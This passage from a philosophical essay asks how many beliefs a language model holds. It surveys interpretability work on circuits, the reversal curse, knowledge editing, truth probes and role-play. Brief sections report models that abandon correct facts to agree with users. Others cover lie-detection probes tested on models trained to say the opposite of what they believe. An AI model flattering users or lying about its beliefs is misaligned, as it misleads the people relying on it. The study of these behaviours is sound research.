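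Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive "or". They examined every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute the function alone, and found 85 that made no errors. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its units, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Testing only two algorithms, they found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. These totals exclude relabellings that only swap 0 and 1.

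Many of the 45,543 explanations differ in which parts of the network they include, so the total doesn't mean that any single unit has that many possible contents. But most circuits allow many assignments, so the explanations also differ in which computations they assign to the same units. In a larger set of networks, increasing each hidden layer from two units to five raised the median number of circuit-based explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody could list all their circuits to check.

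Yavuz did find alternatives in small language models, but they differed in where a state is located rather than in what it represents. One riddle about *The Lion King* had the answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 units from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". For each riddle, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In a Llama model, the full set changed the preferred answer to 10 riddles, and for 7 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. The figures for two other models were 3 out of 10 and 7 out of 8. As with Elliott's mice, more than one physical state fits the role.

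A researcher's methods also affect which circuit they find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

### Starting with behavior

Friedman and Duede think researchers should start with what a model does. They point out that a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones might instead detect what is reasonable, what ordinary people know or what experts believe, because these usually coincide with what is true. Researchers' concepts also affect what they find. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

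Friedman and Duede recommend observing a model while varying its training, instructions, prompts, available tools, and earlier conversation. Researchers can then look inside the model for whatever produces the behavior. Friedman and Duede argue by analogy that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They also want tests so severe that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail.

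Severe tests can rule out many rival contents by separating candidates that usually go together. To find out whether a model's answers depend on truth or on expert opinion, we could ask it about claims that experts once rejected but later evidence confirmed. To find out whether the café's network responds to rain or to any water in the gauge, we could spray water into the gauge with a garden hose.

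Some candidate propositions always predict the same behavior. The two readings of Maria predict the same choices by design, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Watching the awning also won't show which of the café's hidden units represents rain, although tracing the wires back to the gauges would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions at one layer have equivalent effects on a model's output, and concludes that matching behavior can't settle claims about internal representations. Behavioral tests are therefore better at showing which propositions a whole system distinguishes than which internal state represents which proposition.

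Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavior in one context may not carry over to another, and they welcome slow, incremental progress. They are also largely content to set aside whether models have mental states. We could use their method to learn whether to trust a model and still not know how many beliefs it has.

### What happens to the count

Swapping labels doesn't change how many contents there are. The café's network has two hidden states with two different contents, whichever way round we assign them. The same would be true of a network with a state for each of the gazetteer's 35,994,000 propositions. Putnam's method could give every state a new content by permuting the towns and adjusting the relation to match. But a permutation never maps two towns to the same town, so no two states would have the same content. We can therefore count a network's distinct roles without knowing which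 proposition goes with each, and that count is enough to test the finite-dictionary argument.

Other kinds of indeterminacy do change the count. The circuit that never computes B₂ gains a proposition if we allow the mapping that reconstructs B₂. If we allowed every mapping, we could credit a network with the intermediate propositions of any algorithm that performs its task and fits in its layers. We therefore have to decide which mappings to allow before we count intermediate propositions. Occupant indeterminacy can also inflate a count of states. If two separate groups of units can each produce the answer "Simba", we might count one attitude twice.

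Building Chalmers's thought logger would be harder than counting attitudes, because its log has to name the propositions as well. Suppose a model has a state that fits "this claim is true" and "experts believe this claim" equally well. We can count it as one state without knowing which content it has, but to log it we would have to choose one of the two or record that the evidence fits both.

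## When one proposition has no single functional role

Someone who believes that the shop is open will say so when asked, go there for milk and be surprised if the door is locked. In people, these effects usually occur together, so checking one or two is enough to tell whether someone has the belief. In language models, some of them often occur without the others. A model may answer one question as if it believed a proposition and the next as if it had never encountered that proposition, even though no other proposition fits its answers better.

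We could describe such a model as having one unreliable belief, several narrower beliefs or no belief. Lewis allowed a state to count as a belief if it fit the platitudes about belief closely enough, but this leaves open how many of them it can fail to fit.

### Facts recalled in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A, which they called the reversal curse. For instance, a model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to name her son. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes one likely cause. When a model learns to predict Pfeiffer's name after reading Cruise's, it hasn't yet read hers, so it isn't trained to predict his name from hers.

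*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the correct inverse of "A is B" isn't always "B is A". For example, if A is north of B, then B is south of A, not north of it.

Some training methods largely remove the failure to recall a fact in the reverse order. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines whether a model trained this way stores one fact or two. The models saw most facts in both orders, which taught them that the relations were reversible, but saw the test facts in only one. After ordinary next-word training, they gave almost no correct answers in the other order. Models trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in the sentence did much better. On facts about fictional celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86% accuracy and Gemma-3 4B reached 45%. Both fell to zero if training never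 hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

The activations for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart. In the models that write from left to right, a linear classifier couldn't tell the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries. This evidence is suggestive, but they measured the activations just as the model was about to produce a name. The two questions call for different names, so we would expect some distance even if the weights held a single fact.

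Other researchers have found that the failure has more to do with word order than with understanding. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

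If propositions are sets of possible worlds, "Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother" and "Cruise is a child of Pfeiffer, who is a woman" express the same proposition, and the model has a belief that plays only half its functional role. If propositions are more fine-grained, the two sentences can express different propositions, and the model could believe one without the other. The first description seems better to me, because models can use facts in their prompt much more flexibly than facts in their weights. A model that first writes down who Cruise's mother is should then be able to name Pfeiffer's son.

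People have similar gaps. Most people who can spell "bookkeeper" would struggle if asked for an English word with three double letters in a row. We still credit them with a belief about how the word is spelled, even though some questions don't bring it to mind.

### Edits that do not spread

Knowledge-editing methods change a model's weights to replace one fact with another. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the US president from Biden to Trump. The model's answer about the First Lady should then change too, but its answers about the country's capital and currency should not.

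Edits often fail this test. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives an example in which Alice's father is changed to Carol, but the model still names Rose as her mother instead of Carol's spouse. Roi Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2024 to measure such failures. *SUIT* (2025) compared three methods on 100 edits from that benchmark, all about well-known people and things. On facts that follow logically from an edit, the methods scored 19%, 21% and 26%. All three scored zero on one of the two kinds of question that combine the edit with another fact. Yet two of them, AlphaEdit and SUIT, scored 100% when a question used a different name for the subject.

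The edited model has therefore learned more than a response to one wording, but much less than a person learns from news of an election. I would call the result a narrow belief at best. We can learn less from it about beliefs that a model acquired in the usual way, because the editing method may have changed only some of the weights that carried the old belief.

Some of the failures aren't mistakes. Alice's parents need not be married to each other, so a change in the model's belief about her father is not a strong reason to change its belief about her mother. If the model learned the two facts from different texts, it may never have derived one from the other. Both would then be core beliefs, in the sense used in the example of Cynthia's beer.

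### Truth probes

A truth probe is a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. A probe that worked on every statement might be detecting an internal mark of belief. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their data contained no negated sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein recount that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly."

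Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the layer determines whether a probe trained on affirmative sentences also works on negated ones. They scored probes by how often a true statement gets a higher reading than a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored nearly 1 on new sentences of that kind but about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds.

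A little algebra shows how a probe can get everything backwards. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations carry a general truth signal of strength g and another signal, of strength q, that reverses when the sentence contains "not". In affirmative sentences the two signals always agree, so a probe trained only on those sentences learns to read their sum:

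reading = gt + qtp = t(g + qp)

For a negated sentence, the reading is t(g − q), which has the wrong sign whenever q is larger than g. At layer 7, the reversing signal explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general signal about 10%. At layer 12 they explained equal amounts, and in later layers the general signal explained more. The early probes seem to have measured the network's state before it had finished computing whether the sentence was true.

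The same thing can happen without the word "not". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2023 probes against a classifier that uses only the wording. Trained on sentences like "Seven is larger than two" and tested on ones with "smaller than", the wording classifier got every answer wrong, because the number patterns that make one kind of sentence true make the other false. The probe scored 7% on a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% on one with 70 billion, so in the smaller model it had apparently learned little more than the pattern. But probes trained on both kinds of sentence scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where the wording alone gave 49%, so they must detect something more general.

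*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise attributes failures on negation more to the model than to the probe, and finds consistent truth directions only in more capable models. But it counts any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

These studies tested whether a probe trained on one kind of sentence works on another. A probe might fail this test even if the model represents truth well in both. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, avoided this problem by training new probes on each altered set of statements. They added typos, negated sentences, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda. In all ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text.

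This is stronger evidence against a stable mark of truth, since a belief about Paris shouldn't change because of a typo. But some of these failures could come from misreading, because a model can only apply its belief if it works out what the sentence means. Someone with poor French may likewise fail to recognize a French sentence about Paris as true, even if they don't doubt the fact it states.

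### Answers that depend on the prompt

Earlier studies reviewed by Haller and colleagues found that reformatting or paraphrasing a prompt, or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, can change models' answers. Slightly rewording political survey questions could completely change the opinions that models expressed.

A model can be right to change its answer, because a prompt can contain evidence. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) separates good changes from bad ones with puzzles in which the evidence determines exactly what the model should believe at each turn. Without special training, several models failed to update when the evidence changed, changed their answers when it hadn't, and reacted to irrelevant information.

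Models also tend to agree with their users. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël tested eleven open models that could state a fact correctly when asked neutrally but disavowed it when a user expressed the opposite belief. In ten of them, this tendency depended mainly on a single weight matrix. This suggests that the models keep their belief about the fact, and that a separate tendency to agree determines what they say.

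Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for the hidden belief in Llama-3.3-70B. They asked it science and mathematics questions, then asked again while posing as an expert who favored a particular answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 at distinguishing answers the model had changed to agree with the user from answers it had kept. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well, so the activations did differ between the two. But some of the changed answers may not have been lies, since the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematics question.

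Millière and Buckner draw on the distinction between competence and performance. A person who knows how to add can still make mistakes when tired. Similarly, if a model's wrong answers have an identifiable cause, such as a tendency to agree with the user or an unusual format, we can treat them as interference with a belief. If its stated political opinions change whenever the wording does, with no underlying pattern, it is simpler to say that it has no opinion. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find the evidence inconclusive.

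### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the beliefs that researchers read from the state should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
- Coherence: they should be roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
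- Uniformity: the same method of reading them should work for cities, numbers and everything else.
- Use: the model should rely on the state, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output.

No single standard is enough. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe rather than what is true could still meet the first two. To illustrate use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, the state was guiding its advice.

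Uniformity is the standard that functionalists have least reason to accept, because it concerns how easily researchers can find a belief more than what the belief does. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard pragmatic. They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, and would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity appeared when the researchers trained the probes on diverse data.

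Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, definitions and ethics, and found some directions that tracked truth in all of them and others that tracked it in only one. Pushing along the specialized directions made Llama more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. So a model may not use its most general representation of truth, and the representations it does use may be specific to one subject.

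### Fragmented belief

Some philosophers think people's beliefs are piecemeal, or fragmented, as well. On this view, a person has several fairly coherent bodies of belief that guide them in different situations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use one version of this idea, separate stores of beliefs, to explain Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street.

Fragmentation allows for contradictory beliefs, and it can also explain why information is available for one task but not another. It suits language models too, since a prompt could determine which fragment the model uses. But if every new wording counted as a new fragment, the theory would fit any behavior and predict nothing. To avoid this, a fragment should explain answers to questions that researchers didn't use to identify it.

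Fragmentation's effect on the count depends on what is being counted. With eight possible worlds, Maria had 255 possible whole states of belief. With two independent fragments, she has 255 × 255 = 65,025 such states, but the number of propositions she can believe is still 255. If she believes in both fragments that it is raining, she holds one attitude twice, since the type and content are the same. Counting each fragment's beliefs separately would give up to 510 possible beliefs, but no new contents.

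### Believing, supposing, wanting and attributing

Attitudes also differ in type, and researchers know much less about how networks represent these differences. Chalmers notes that existing work has paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

Most of the relevant experiments concern beliefs that a model attributes to someone else. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) identified attention heads in Mistral-7B from which a probe could decode the beliefs of a story's protagonist with over 75% accuracy. A probe could also decode what an all-knowing observer would believe. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied stories in which two characters change two objects, possibly without seeing each other's actions.

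Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." They found two separate mechanisms in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A "value slot" holds the color in the same format whether it is believed or real, with no label marking "blue" as Anna's belief. A "router", active when the model reads a question about the text, selects which color to retrieve.

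To test this, they found directions that controlled answers about what Anna believes and used them to change answers about reality, which moved 87% to 95% of the way to the new color. The routers were much more specific. One that switched answers to questions about belief had at most a 16% effect on questions about reality, and almost none in two of the models. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* extends the result to fiction, counterfactuals and other times, and finds that a shared router works across all of them.

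This is good evidence that a network can separate a content from the setting it belongs to, but it isn't direct evidence about the network's own attitudes. If a model represents that Anna believes the cup is blue, Anna's belief is part of the content. The model's attitude to that content could still be belief, just as Ahmed can believe that Maria hopes for rain.

Counterfactuals come closer to supposing, since a model that works out what would follow if the cup were blue is supposing that it is. Fiction is similar, though results from truth probes make it harder to distinguish from belief. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on scientific facts also separated true from false statements about stories, such as the statement that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. The model may represent fictional and real truths partly in the same way, or it may simply believe, correctly, that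 Frodo does this in the story.

There is some evidence for a state of having no view. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models with statements that were true, false or neither. Probes that could only label a statement true or false often confidently gave one of those labels to statements that were neither. Probes with a third label did substantially better.

Changing the task can matter too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the original one. That might reflect the difference between considering a proposition and judging it, or just the difference between two prompts.

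None of these experiments compares wanting a proposition to be true with believing that it is. For a fair test, researchers would find an internal state that a model uses when it believes a door is open, then check whether the same content appears with a different marker when the model's goal is to open the door. Friedman and Duede's warning about probes that can't separate belief from acceptance would also apply here.

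### Contents times types

If a network can have m types of attitude to each of n contents, it can have n × m attitudes. With belief, desire and supposition, it could have 107,982,000 attitudes to the gazetteer's 35,994,000 propositions. But this multiplication assumes that every type can combine with every content.

A thermostat shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose it can register any whole number of degrees from 40 to 90 but can be set only to targets from 60 to 75. In Chalmers's generalized sense, it has 51 possible beliefs and 16 possible desires. That makes 67 attitudes, not 51 × 2 = 102. In general, the total is the sum of the number of contents available to each type:

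total = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ

The number of distinct attitudes equals n × m only if each of the m attitude types can take all n contents. A language model, for example, might be able to believe far more propositions than it can want to be true.

Independence also affects how many parts the network needs. If each combination had its own feature, 51 contents and two types would take up to 102 features. If the network could attach a reusable type marker to any content, it would need only 53. The slot and router are reusable in this way, because Steele and colleagues could change either the color or the setting without changing the other. Their results also suggest a limit to this reuse, since in the one model they tested on beliefs about beliefs, the slot still worked but the network needed a different router.

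### Whose attitude it is

Counting attitudes also requires deciding what has them. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, considers three candidates: the abstract model, a copy running on a server, and that copy's short-lived activity in one conversation. He rejects the abstract model because abstract things have no causal powers of their own. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation apply first to the language model, and questions about action to the chatbot built on it.

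The choice matters most when a model speaks as a character. Suppose a user asks it to play a conspiracy theorist, and it says that the Moon landings were fake. The model may be pretending while believing that they were real, or the character, as a pattern of behavior lasting for the conversation, may have the false belief.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether probes follow the facts or the character in such cases. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, and tested eight published probes. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. A probe can't succeed in that comparison merely by noticing that the model is playing a part.

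The probes might simply be bad at finding the model's own beliefs, so this doesn't show that the model has adopted the character's. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning was 82% accurate, but partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up there.

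A thousand characters who all think that the Moon landings were fake add only one distinct belief to the count. If the model is the only believer, however, what each character thinks is part of the content of the model's beliefs, and each character adds a new proposition that this character thinks the landings were fake. To distinguish two such characters in one story, the network has to bind each belief to the character who holds it.

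A character's belief can have a rich functional role within a conversation. If a model plays a conspiracy theorist who believes the moon landings were faked, the character may draw conclusions from that belief, defend it against objections and refuse to visit a space museum. Whether the model also holds the belief depends partly on what it does after the user ends the role-play. If it then uses the real dates of the landings to help with a history essay, the character's belief had no effect outside the story.
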